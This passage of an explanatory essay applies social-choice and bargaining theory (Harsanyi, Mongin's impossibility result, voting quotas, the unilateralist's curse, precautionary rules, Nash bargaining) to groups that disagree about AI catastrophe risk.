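So far, the panel of five has disagreed only about the risk. Real groups also disagree about which outcomes are good, so a group that wants to maximise expected utility has to combine its members' values as well as their credences. Most people would also want the group to obey the Pareto principle, which requires it to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. But when members differ in both beliefs and values, the group can usually maximise expected utility and obey the Pareto principle only by following one member's preferences.

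### When everyone shares the same probabilities

The conflict doesn't arise when people agree about the probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that a group and all its members maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. He also assumed a mild version of the Pareto principle, which requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility for any outcome is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) explains.

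Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism, but the theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. Baccelli and Pivato (2020), in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)*, also recall the economist Amartya Sen's objection that these utilities describe people's attitudes to risk, which may not match how well off each outcome would leave them.

Shared probabilities help because they tie the group's judgment to its members' judgments. If two people agree on the probabilities, and the group gives their utilities the weights *a* and *b*, then for any option

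group's expected utility = *a* × first person's expected utility + *b* × second person's expected utility.

If both people expect to gain from an option and the weights are positive, both terms are positive, so the group expects to gain too. A similar argument works when people have different beliefs but identical values and the group uses a linear pool, which was the case for the panel of five.

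### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob must decide whether to build a powerful AI system. Waiting is worth 0 to both. Alice is 90% sure the AI would stay under human control, which she would welcome. Bob is 90% sure it would escape control, which he would welcome because he thinks AI would be a worthy successor to humanity. He fears that a controlled AI would become a tool of tyranny.

| | Alice | Bob | Group, using averages |
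|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that AI stays under control | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Value if it does | +10 | −30 | −10 |
| Value if it doesn't | −30 | +10 | −10 |
| Expected value of building | +6 | +6 | −10 |

Alice's expected value from building is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = +6, and Bob's is the same with the outcomes reversed, so both want to build. But a group that averages their credences and their values expects −10 and should wait.

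A different pooling rule wouldn't help. The averaged value of building is −10 whether or not the AI stays under control, so the group expects −10 whatever probability it uses. If they build, one of them will gain 10 and the other will lose 30. They agree to build only because each is confident of being the one who gains.

Changing the weights on their values doesn't help much either. If the group gives Alice's values four times the weight of Bob's, controlled AI is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = +2 and uncontrolled AI is worth −22. The group would then need to be about 92% sure that the AI would be controlled before building it, and even Alice is only 90% sure. To approve what both of them want, the group has to come very close to adopting both the values and the beliefs of one person.

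Such reversals don't require extreme views. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts an example published by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1968. One person thinks the first of two possible situations has a 20% chance, and the other thinks 70%. Both expect more from option *y* than from option *x*, by 5.0 to 4.4 for one and 6.9 to 4.1 for the other. But when their probabilities and values are averaged, *x* has the higher expected value, by 6 to 4.45. Raiffa thought that a decision-maker advised by two such experts should trust the averages over their unanimous recommendation.

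### Why one member has to win

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved an early version of the general result in 1979. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved a stronger one, set out in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1993) and published in a journal in 1995. It applies under four conditions:

- The members and the group all maximise expected utility, each with a single probability for every event.
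- The group obeys the Pareto principle.
- There is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way.
- No member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the other members' probabilities, and the same is true of their utilities.

The group must then have a dictator, whose probabilities and utilities become the group's. Even dictatorship is impossible under a stronger Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer an option if at least one member does and nobody objects. If the dictator were indifferent and nobody objected to another member's preference, the group would have to adopt that preference instead of following the dictator.

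A bet between Alice and Bob shows the conflict. If the AI stays under control, Alice gains one unit of utility and Bob loses one, and if it escapes, the reverse happens. Each also gives up 0.1 to take part. Each is 90% confident of winning, so each expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 and wants the bet. But their total utility falls by 0.2 whether or not the AI escapes, so a group that maximizes that total would reject the bet whatever it believes about AI.

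If the group counted Alice's utility twice, Bob's stake could be two units instead of one, and the weighted gains and losses would cancel again, leaving only the cost of taking part. The same adjustment works for any two positive weights. A group that never overrules a unanimous preference must therefore give either Alice or Bob no weight.

Suppose the group uses only Alice's values and ignores Bob's. If its credences differed from hers, she would like some option that the group didn't. If that option also included something that Bob wanted and Alice didn't care about, both of them would prefer it, but the group would still reject it. So to respect unanimous preferences, the group must adopt Alice's credences as well as her values.

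Even a small disagreement is enough to create the conflict, though a large one makes it more dramatic. The bet would also work if the two credences were 5% and 6%, as long as its odds were set between them and the cost was small enough.

The fourth condition is the easiest to avoid. When one member's views happen to be a combination of the others', a rule without a dictator may exist. This is more likely in a large group that distinguishes only a few outcomes, but it would be unwise for a procedure to rely on it.

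In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin tried another way to avoid the conflict, which was to let the value of an outcome depend on the circumstances in which it happens. Money, for example, may be worth less to someone who is about to die. If this dependence has no limits, the conflict disappears, but we can no longer work out a person's probabilities from their choices. A strong preference for building AI could then reflect either confidence that it will be safe or a high value placed on safe AI. When Mongin added enough structure to separate the two again, versions of the impossibility returned.

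### Does the agreement have any authority?

Mongin responded by giving up the Pareto principle in its general form. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), which he wrote in 1997, argues that agreement on an option should not count in its favor when people reach it for conflicting reasons. He called such agreement spurious unanimity.

He argues that an observer judging what is best for a society needs a reason to rank one option above another. A bare preference isn't such a reason, because it may reflect only a taste or a failure to think about the consequences. The observer must therefore look at why people hold their preferences. If people agree for conflicting reasons, the observer can't accept all of those reasons, and the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between them. Their agreement therefore doesn't settle the question, but the observer isn't committed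 to the opposite option either.

Mongin imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some residents want it because they expect outside influence to end their traditional way of life, which they dislike. The rest value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience without threatening their traditions. An international organisation would pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks it shouldn't treat the residents' agreement as a case for building it. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two men who agree to fight a duel, each at least 85% sure that he will win.

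These examples are persuasive because the people involved can't all have accurate beliefs. Alice and Bob are in the same position, because Bob would expect −26 from building instead of +6 if he adopted Alice's credences. Mongin also applies the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both prefer building the bridge. He considers this agreement spurious too. This extension seems much less convincing, because both groups know what they are getting and neither has made a mistake, as in many ordinary political compromises.

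Nehring (2005) gives the best defence of deferring to unanimity anyway, in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*. He imagines two business partners considering an investment that will pay back ten times its cost if two independent conditions are both met, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the first condition a 90% chance and the second 10%, and the other does the reverse. Both put the chance of success at 9%, too low to justify investing. But if they average their estimates for each condition, they get 50% for both and a 25% chance of success, so as a group they should invest.

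The partners disagree only about probabilities, but the case raises the same question of when a group may overrule all its members. Nehring assumes that they have already heard each other's views, so both reject the 25% estimate and imposing it would be paternalistic. He argues that reasonable people may start from different assumptions, so their disagreement doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly. Even if someone has, he adds, people are entitled to make their own mistakes with their own money.

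The second reason is no longer convincing when people decide on behalf of others. Nehring argues that if the partners were trustees of a fund for a child, their preferences would matter only as evidence about what is good for the child. A panel that decides whether to build powerful AI is much more like these trustees than like Alice and Bob, who may be free to gamble with their own futures.

Overruling everyone still makes the decision less legitimate. If the group waits, every member has to accept a decision that none of them wanted, based on beliefs and values that none of them holds. Mongin distinguishes what he is criticizing from the democratic idea that citizens' decisions should bind them. He thinks spurious agreement is probably a problem for democracy too, but not a reason to abandon it. A unanimous vote by everyone affected might therefore be legitimate even if it was poor evidence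 that the policy was good.

### Counting only some agreements

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on, such as a lottery with known odds. They prove that a group satisfies this restricted principle exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities and its utilities are a linear combination of theirs. With further conditions to rule out negative weights, this gives a linear pool of beliefs and a weighted sum of values. With equal weights, Alice and Bob would choose to wait.

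This is another argument for the linear pool, but almost no unanimous preference about AI policy would count under the restricted principle, because people disagree about the probability of almost every outcome that matters. The principle also does not determine the weights, and even allows a dictator unless the group separately requires every member to have some weight.

Another problem is that people can agree on a probability that an outsider could tell is wrong. In an example from Mongin, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, replacing it afterwards. Anyone who draws a white ball thinks there is only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, since the other person would also have to draw one. If both people report 10%, an observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social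 aggregation* (2024) raises the same kind of objection to the restricted principle, which can bind a group to a preference that every member would drop after sharing what they know. Discussion before the vote reduces this problem but may not remove it.

Metschl describes a different restriction, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, under which a unanimous preference counts only if each person would keep it after adopting any other member's probabilities. Alice and Bob's shared preference fails this test, because each would expect −26 using the other's probabilities. The test can approve options on which people's estimates differ, so it covers more cases than the restricted principle. But Alice may see no reason to judge a plan by beliefs she is convinced are wrong.

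*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a more permissive test. Everyone affected by a change must prefer it, and there must be at least one probability that, if they all shared it, would lead them all to prefer the change. Nobody has to hold that belief. The test rules out a bet on the price of oil, because no single probability could make both sides expect to win. It allows an investor who gives a start-up a 30% chance of success to fund a founder who gives it 90%, because the deal makes sense to both at either figure.

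Building is worthwhile for Alice only if the chance of control is above 75%, and for Bob only if it is below 25%. No probability satisfies both, so their agreement is a bet. This test is practical because a regulator needs to know people's values but not their exact beliefs, so exaggerated risk estimates can't affect the second part of the test. Gilboa and colleagues suggest the test for trades between institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds.

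The test's result depends heavily on which outcomes are listed. Suppose someone adds a third outcome, in which AI creates a paradise worth +100 to both Alice and Bob. Both think this has no chance of happening, but if they shared a 90% credence in it, both would want to build, so the plan now passes. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which is particularly serious for AI because people so often describe its possible benefits as nearly unlimited.

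Other economists would allow only probabilities that lie between the members' own, which would exclude the paradise. Gilboa and colleagues resist this because once people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and perhaps all are. Their test also doesn't rank every pair of options. It can show that an agreement deserves respect, but when an agreement fails the test, the group still needs another way to decide.

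### Letting the group hold a range of probabilities

The impossibility theorem assumes that everyone has one precise probability for each event. Many people don't, and a group doesn't have to either. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group holds a set of probabilities, each a weighted average of its members' beliefs.

In a common version of this approach, a person ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high at every probability they find plausible. Otherwise they suspend judgment. Suppose Alice finds any chance of control between 40% and 95% plausible, and Bob any chance between 5% and 60%. For Alice, building has an expected utility of +8 at 95% and −14 at 40%, so she no longer has a firm preference. Neither does Bob, so there is no unanimous preference to respect.

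*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes an earlier theorem that generalizes this. A group can obey the ordinary Pareto principle and count everyone's values if at least one probability is plausible to all its members, though the group may often be unable to choose. If everyone firmly prefers an option, they all prefer it at that shared probability, and Harsanyi's reasoning applies there.

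Kurata and Nakamura's December 2025 result concerns people who suspend judgment. They propose adding a second principle to the ordinary one: if no member ranks *X* at least as high as *Y*, the group shouldn't either. They argue that people who decline to endorse an option may have good reasons, which the ordinary principle ignores.

This second principle leads to an impossibility again, even when everyone finds the same range of probabilities plausible. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept any chance of control from 10% to 90%. Alice can't say that waiting is at least as good as building, because building is worth +6 to her at 90%, and Bob can't say it because building is worth +6 to him at 10%. Under the second principle, the group then can't say it either. But when their values are weighted equally, building is worth −10 at every probability in the range, so the group should clearly prefer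 waiting.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when members' values differ enough, the group can satisfy the new principle only by counting the values of one member, or of members who all hold the same precise probability. Agreeing on a range is therefore not enough. Alice and Bob accept the same range but rely on opposite ends of it, so their shared refusal to endorse waiting is another case of spurious unanimity.

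This is a weaker reason to worry than Mongin's theorem, because the new principle is easier to give up. When every member is undecided, the group can decide without overruling anyone's firm preference, and helping it decide may be the reason for having a procedure. Kurata and Nakamura respond by limiting the principle to options whose outcomes everyone ranks the same way. The group can then count everyone's values, but for every way of picking one plausible probability from each member, its own set of probabilities must include some weighted average of those picked. Any probability that all the members find plausible must therefore be in the set, so if they share a wide range, the set may be too wide to support a choice.

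### When optimists and pessimists back the same policy

Agreement between AI optimists and pessimists is not always spurious. Suppose both camps support an emergency system for shutting down dangerous AI. Each camp gives up 1 to have the system, which would save it 200 if an AI escaped control. An optimist who puts the chance of escape at 1% expects a net gain of 0.01 × 200 − 1 = +1, and a pessimist who puts it at 30% expects +59. They disagree about how much they need the system, but they want it for the same reason. Both expect to gain from it at any probability of escape above 0.5%, so their agreement passes both Levi's test and the no-betting test.

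A law that requires AI companies to publish safety tests is a harder case. Optimists may support it because they expect reassuring results that will lead to looser rules, while pessimists may support it because they expect alarming results that will lead to a ban. If each side cares only about getting the rules it prefers, they are betting against each other, as Alice and Bob were. But if both sides want the rules to follow the evidence, even when it goes against them, they share a reason to test. Both sides would vote for the law in either case, so a panel would have to ask its members whether they would still support it if they expected the other side's results.

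Asking about beliefs and values separately can give people a reason to lie. If Alice and Bob know that averaging their true answers would lead the group to wait, Bob can report Alice's credences and values as his own. The averages then give +6, and the group builds. Both of them prefer that result, so neither has a reason to expose the lie.

An alliance like theirs also depends on continued disagreement. If new evidence brought Alice and Bob to the same credence, at least one of them would withdraw support, and both would if that credence were between 25% and 75%. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk suggests that such disagreements can persist through months of serious argument, which may be long enough to pass a law or approve a system. The coalition could later repeal a law that one side came to regret, but it might not be able to recall an AI that had escaped control.

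## Whose estimate decides under a veto, a majority vote or a precautionary rule?

A vote lets a group act without agreeing on a probability. Each member of the panel of five can compare their own estimate with the 10% threshold and vote to proceed or stop. The panel then needs only a quota, the number of votes it takes to proceed. But when everyone uses the same threshold, a quota of *k* votes means that the *k*th lowest estimate determines the outcome, so choosing the quota also means choosing whose estimate counts.

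| Votes needed to proceed | Estimate that decides | Result | Votes that must change to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's 0.1% | Proceed | 3 |
| 2 | B's 1% | Proceed | 2 |
| 3 | C's 5% | Proceed | 1 |
| 4 | D's 20% | Stop | 1 |
| 5 | E's 60% | Stop | 2 |

Majority rule therefore gives the same decision as the median. Unanimity gives everyone a veto, so the most pessimistic estimate decides.

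Voting leaves little room for exaggeration, because E's vote counts the same whether E puts the risk at 11% or 99%. A member who cares only about making the right choice can't gain by voting against their own view, so an insincere vote would need another motive, such as the promise of a job with the developer. One such vote could overturn a majority decision on this panel, but only because opinion is so evenly split. If all five members thought the system safe, stopping it would take three insincere votes under majority rule and one under unanimity.

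Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016), in *A Capture Theory of Committees*, model an outsider who wants a project approved and can bribe the experts judging it. They recommend unanimity, because the outsider must then win over even the least corruptible member. They also cite Dal Bó's result that lower voting thresholds can make bribery almost free if votes are public. The outsider promises each member a large payment for a yes vote if it is decisive, and a trivial one otherwise. If everyone expects the others to vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so each member votes yes for the trivial payment. This fails under unanimity, where every yes vote is decisive. But a rival who wanted to block the project would need to bribe only one member under that rule.

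### How high should the quota be?

Raising the number of votes needed for approval prevents some wrong approvals but causes more wrong rejections. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses this trade-off. Suppose each of five members, judging independently, approves 80% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones.

| Votes needed to proceed | Safe systems approved | Dangerous systems approved |
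|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 67% |
| 2 | 99% | 26% |
| 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 4 | 74% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% |

If half of all systems are dangerous and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good, the best quota is four votes. That quota stays best while a catastrophe is between 4 and 64 times as bad, and above 64 unanimity is better. But if only one system in ten is dangerous, a simple majority is best at the same ratio of nine. The panel therefore can't choose the best quota without some idea of how common dangerous systems are, which is close to the question its members disagree about.

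A high quota can also be too cautious if the members are already cautious. Suppose half of all systems are still dangerous and the ratio is still nine, but each member approves only 60% of safe systems and 5% of dangerous ones. The best quota would then fall from four votes to two.

These calculations assume that people vote according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why they might not when a jury must be unanimous to convict. The same logic applies to a panel that must be unanimous to proceed. A member's vote matters only if the other four vote to proceed. In the 80/20 example, a member with alarming evidence would therefore infer that the other four had all seen reassuring evidence. The five pieces of evidence together would put the odds that the system was safe at 64 to 1, so the member should vote to proceed. If everyone reasons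 this way, their votes no longer reveal much about what they know. Unanimity can then make both kinds of error likely, and a larger jury can be more likely to convict an innocent person than a smaller one.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* gives this some support. Groups of three or six people faced a similar choice, and under unanimity a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. But *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) finds that honest voting can be rational once the model includes discussion or mistrials, and that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

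The problem is probably less serious for a panel on AI risk, because members would treat one another's votes as evidence only if they respected one another's judgment. If D has already heard A's arguments and rejected them, D learns very little from A's vote. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration were in much the same position, so a pessimist from that project would probably have used a veto.

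### When anyone can go ahead alone

Without a collective rule, any actor can proceed alone, so the effective quota is one and the most optimistic actor decides, as in the earlier example of nations able to cool the planet. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting bias towards action the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a system is too dangerous to launch, but each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. Likewise, if each of five members with a veto has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, there is a 41% chance that someone blocks it. These chances are lower when mistakes are shared. If all five developers relied on the same flawed safety test, the chance of a launch could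 be as low as 10%.

One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasoning. They may still disagree afterwards, though, and some information is too dangerous to share.

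Another option is for each actor to correct for the curse privately. Winning bidders at auctions tend to overpay, so sensible bidders offer less than they think an item is worth. Similarly, a developer who wants to launch should ask how good the project is likely to be, given that everyone else has decided against it. In the paper's model, a project's true value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever their estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all agents. But the correction depends on respecting the judgment of those who held back, so the developers most convinced that their critics are confused are the least likely to make it.

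Under the third remedy, each actor keeps their own opinion but defers to the group when acting. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action. A majority vote does better, and in simulations with five actors its results came close to those of someone who knew each project's true value. If a vote is impossible, each actor can try to predict its result. American microbiologists used a related approach in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until the Asilomar Conference agreed on safety guidelines the following year.

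Bostrom and colleagues propose a vote limited to those able to undertake the project. They recognise that this could skew the result, because people who thought a technology was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to use it. A vote among AI developers would leave those people out.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it may not, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But they suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse helped offset their conformity. The historical argument is also weaker for AI catastrophe, because humanity survived every mistake in the record.

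In a race, the developer most worried about a catastrophe may move the fastest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who each trust their own safety work more than a rival's. The worse they think a catastrophe would be, the more reason they have to launch first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about two states with nearly equal capabilities. If each thinks the potential harm from a catastrophe outweighs what it expects to gain from racing, both have a selfish reason to pause.

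### Judging each option by its worst case

A precautionary rule gives extra weight to an option's possible bad outcomes. The best-known formal version is maxmin expected utility, which calculates each option's expected utility at every probability in a set and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. With the utilities used earlier, proceeding has an expected utility of 10 − 100*p*, which ranges from +9.9 at A's estimate to −50 at E's. Declining has a utility of 0, which is better than −50, so the panel declines.

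Under maxmin, the panel would proceed only if every estimate were below 10%, so the most pessimistic member decides, as under unanimity. Any member can also stop the project by reporting 99%.

This result assumes that declining is safe. Suppose A thinks that without AI there is a 70% chance of a war that AI would have prevented, and that the war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. The worst expected utility of declining is then 0.7 × (−90) = −63, which is below −50, so the panel proceeds. A's estimate decides the outcome because A is the most pessimistic about declining. A precautionary rule therefore favours declining only if its dangers look smaller than those of proceeding.

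Several rules soften maxmin:

- The panel can take a weighted average of the best and worst cases. It then proceeds only if the worst case gets less than about 17% of the weight. The three middle members have no influence.
- It can combine a best guess with the worst case. If the best guess is the median of 5%, proceeding is worth +5, and giving the worst case just over 9% of the weight is enough to stop it.
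- It can minimise its greatest possible regret, meaning how much worse its choice could turn out than the best choice at the true probability. Proceeding would cost 50 if E were right, and declining would cost 9.9 if A were right, so the panel declines. But if the highest estimate were 15%, the greatest regret from proceeding would be only 5, and the panel would proceed. Maxmin would still stop it.
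- It can discard the highest estimates before applying maxmin. Dropping one leaves D's 20% as the worst case, and dropping two leaves C's 5%. This is the same as lowering the quota from five votes to four, then three.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the regret rule to decide how much computing power to commit to safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be. It compares 13 sets of assumptions and measures regret in percentage points of catastrophe risk. The result still depends on which sets are included, since adding one extreme set can change the greatest regret.

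Worst-case reasoning can also apply to how people learn about a danger. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a regulator doesn't know what evidence developers will receive, so it seeks the policy that does best under the least favourable learning process. The result supports hard quotas on the use of a technology, because without them even mildly optimistic developers could cause unlimited losses.

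### People also differ in how much risk they will accept

The *k*th lowest estimate decides the vote under these quotas only because everyone on the panel shares a 10% threshold. If C still thought the risk was 5% but would accept no more than 1%, C would vote to stop and the majority would change, even though nobody had changed their estimate. When thresholds differ, the member who casts a veto may be the one least willing to accept risk rather than the one with the highest estimate. Where anyone can act alone, the first to launch may simply be the person least averse to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to deploy transformative AI to be made by a few political leaders or company heads, whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk.

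Their model shows how much the threshold depends on such attitudes. A planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and a gamble on AI, which either causes immediate extinction or makes growth much faster. The utility of consuming an amount *C* is

(*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ),

where a higher θ (theta) means greater aversion to risk. At θ = 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of *C*. If *W*₀ is total future utility without AI and *W*₁ is the total if AI goes well, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *W*₀ / *W*₁. The table assumes that the planner discounts future utility by 3% a year.

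| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 5% | If AI raises growth to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

The sharp drop occurs because utility can't exceed 1 / (θ − 1) when θ is above 1, so people already close to that ceiling have little to gain from faster growth and almost everything to lose from extinction. Growiec and Prettner prefer θ = 1.5, in line with most estimates of individuals' risk aversion. But they warn that people's willingness to risk their own income may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

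The low figures also depend on how close to the ceiling people are today. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and the published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. If it were 50 times instead, the highest acceptable risk at θ = 1.5 and 30% growth would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. The main calculations also leave out any lives that AI might save by curing diseases, which would raise the acceptable risk further. Bostrom's simplest model counts little besides lives saved, which is largely why its highest acceptable risk is 97%.

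If the panel's catastrophe meant extinction, these thresholds could matter more than the quota. At a threshold of 97%, all five members would vote to proceed, so any quota would allow the launch. At 45%, only E would object, so only a unanimity requirement would block the launch. At 0.28%, only A would vote to proceed, so the launch would go ahead only if one vote were enough. At 0.001%, nobody would vote for it.

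## How would bargaining between opposed views of the risk settle the matter?

A vote to launch or stop a system can leave the losing side with nothing. Bargaining offers that side something, because opponents often care most about different things and each can concede what matters less to it. The most relevant theory comes from work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right.

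### The moral parliament

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) suggests imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who is 90% sure of egoism and 10% sure of utilitarianism might donate part of her income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly, because the utilitarian delegates would have given up their influence on everything else to win the issue they cared about most.

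Ordinary majority rule would give those delegates no leverage, since a bloc with 90% of the seats never needs anyone else's votes. Bostrom therefore imagined delegates who believe their votes set the odds of a lottery. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea as proportional-chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and make deals.

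Suppose 60 of 100 delegates want to launch an AI system and 40 want to ban it. Each bloc values getting its way at 1 and losing at 0. Under majority rule, the larger bloc gets 1 and has no reason to negotiate. Under proportional-chances voting, a lottery picks the winner and each option's chance equals its share of the vote, so the blocs expect 0.6 and 0.4. If someone proposes a delay for safety testing that both blocs value at 0.8, all 100 delegates should vote for it, which makes it certain to win. A bloc of 95 would expect 0.95 from the lottery and would reject the same delay. Minorities therefore have some bargaining power, but a very small minority can win only small concessions.

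Newberry and Ord give the example of a woman choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. The theory she finds most likely recommends the pork pie, and the dish most likely to be permissible is linguine with clams. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

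Because the lottery could still pick an option that almost every delegate rejects, the option with the most votes wins in both versions of the parliament. The delegates never find out that there was no lottery.

### When the delegates are real people

Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would see through this trick, at least over time. A real group must therefore either run the lottery and abide by the result, or give up the majority's main reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord also suggest assuming that delegates don't misrepresent their preferences, but nobody can assume this about real negotiators.

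The weights are also harder to justify for a group. One person can weight moral theories by her own credence in them, but a group has no credence of its own until it has merged its members' opinions. If it instead weights each view by how many members hold it, the balance of the parliament depends on whom the organisers invited.

Real optimists and pessimists also disagree about facts. Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that bargaining models of moral uncertainty, including for the most part his own, give every imagined party the same beliefs about what each action would cause. In a negotiation over AI, each party would instead be a risk worldview, which combines values with beliefs about how dangerous AI is. Each would judge a deal by its own probabilities, and bargaining has no way to exclude bets like Alice and Bob's agreement to build.

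### The Nash bargaining solution

A parliament leaves open which compromise the delegates would reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, answer this with a formula that extends work by the mathematician John Nash. The parties choose the option that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^*w*₁ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^*w*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)^*w*ₙ,

where *u* is what an option is worth to a party, *d* is what that party would get if the talks failed, and *w* is its weight. The set of *d* values is the disagreement point. The formula considers only options that leave every party at least as well off as failure would.

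Multiplying the parties' gains favours options that share them more equally. With equal weights, an option that gives two parties gains of 4 and 4 scores 16, while one that gives them 2 and 6 scores 12. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four requirements, and only Nash's equal-weight rule satisfies them all. Rescaling a party's utilities must not change the result. No other option may be better than the chosen one for one party and at least as good for the rest. Parties in identical positions must do equally well, and removing an unchosen option must make no difference.

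Suppose AI pessimists and optimists have equal weight and must settle the pace of AI development and the use of a research budget. The pessimists value control of the pace at 0.9 and control of the budget at 0.1. The optimists value them at 0.4 and 0.6. If the talks fail, a coin toss gives one side control of everything, so each side's expected value is 0.5.

The budget should go to the optimists, who care about it more. Let *x* be the pessimists' share of the say over the pace, which could mean their chance of setting it. The pessimists then get 0.9*x*, and the optimists get 0.6 + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 1 − 0.4*x*. Subtracting 0.5 from each, the parties maximise

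(0.9*x* − 0.5) × (0.5 − 0.4*x*).

This is largest when *x* is 0.65 / 0.72, or about 90%. The pessimists get about 0.81 and the optimists about 0.64, so both do better than with the coin toss.

The formula also favours options that nobody likes best but everyone likes fairly well. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, each of two parties values its own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. The compromise wins whenever both parties have at least 30% of the weight. A party cannot gain by splitting into factions with the same views if the factions share its original weight, but it could gain if every new organisation it founded were counted as a full party.

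### Who benefits if the talks fail?

Bargaining between moral theories in one person's head is only a metaphor, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have to choose a disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails. They consider several, including the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery over which theory to follow, and doing nothing. Negotiations over AI have a real default, and the result depends heavily on what it is. In the table, only the default changes, while both sides' values and weights stay the same.

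| If the talks fail | Pessimists' say over pace | Pessimists' share of budget | Value to pessimists | Value to optimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss decides everything | 90% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Everyone builds, and the sides split the budget equally | 40% | 0% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Nobody builds, and the sides split the budget equally | 100% | 50% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Each side gets nothing | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

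If any developer can act alone, the default is that everyone builds, and the pessimists have to make concessions for every bit of caution. If nobody may build without an agreement, the pessimists already control the pace, even though the two sides have equal weight. The parties then reach no deal, because the optimists can offer only the rest of a budget that the pessimists hardly care about.

A party can also gain by making failure worse for the other side. In the coin-toss case, suppose the optimists threaten to start a reckless race if the talks fail, which would leave the pessimists worse off by 0.2 and the optimists by only 0.05. If the pessimists believe the threat, the bargain gives them 0.77 instead of 0.81, and the optimists' share rises from 0.64 to 0.66 without any race.

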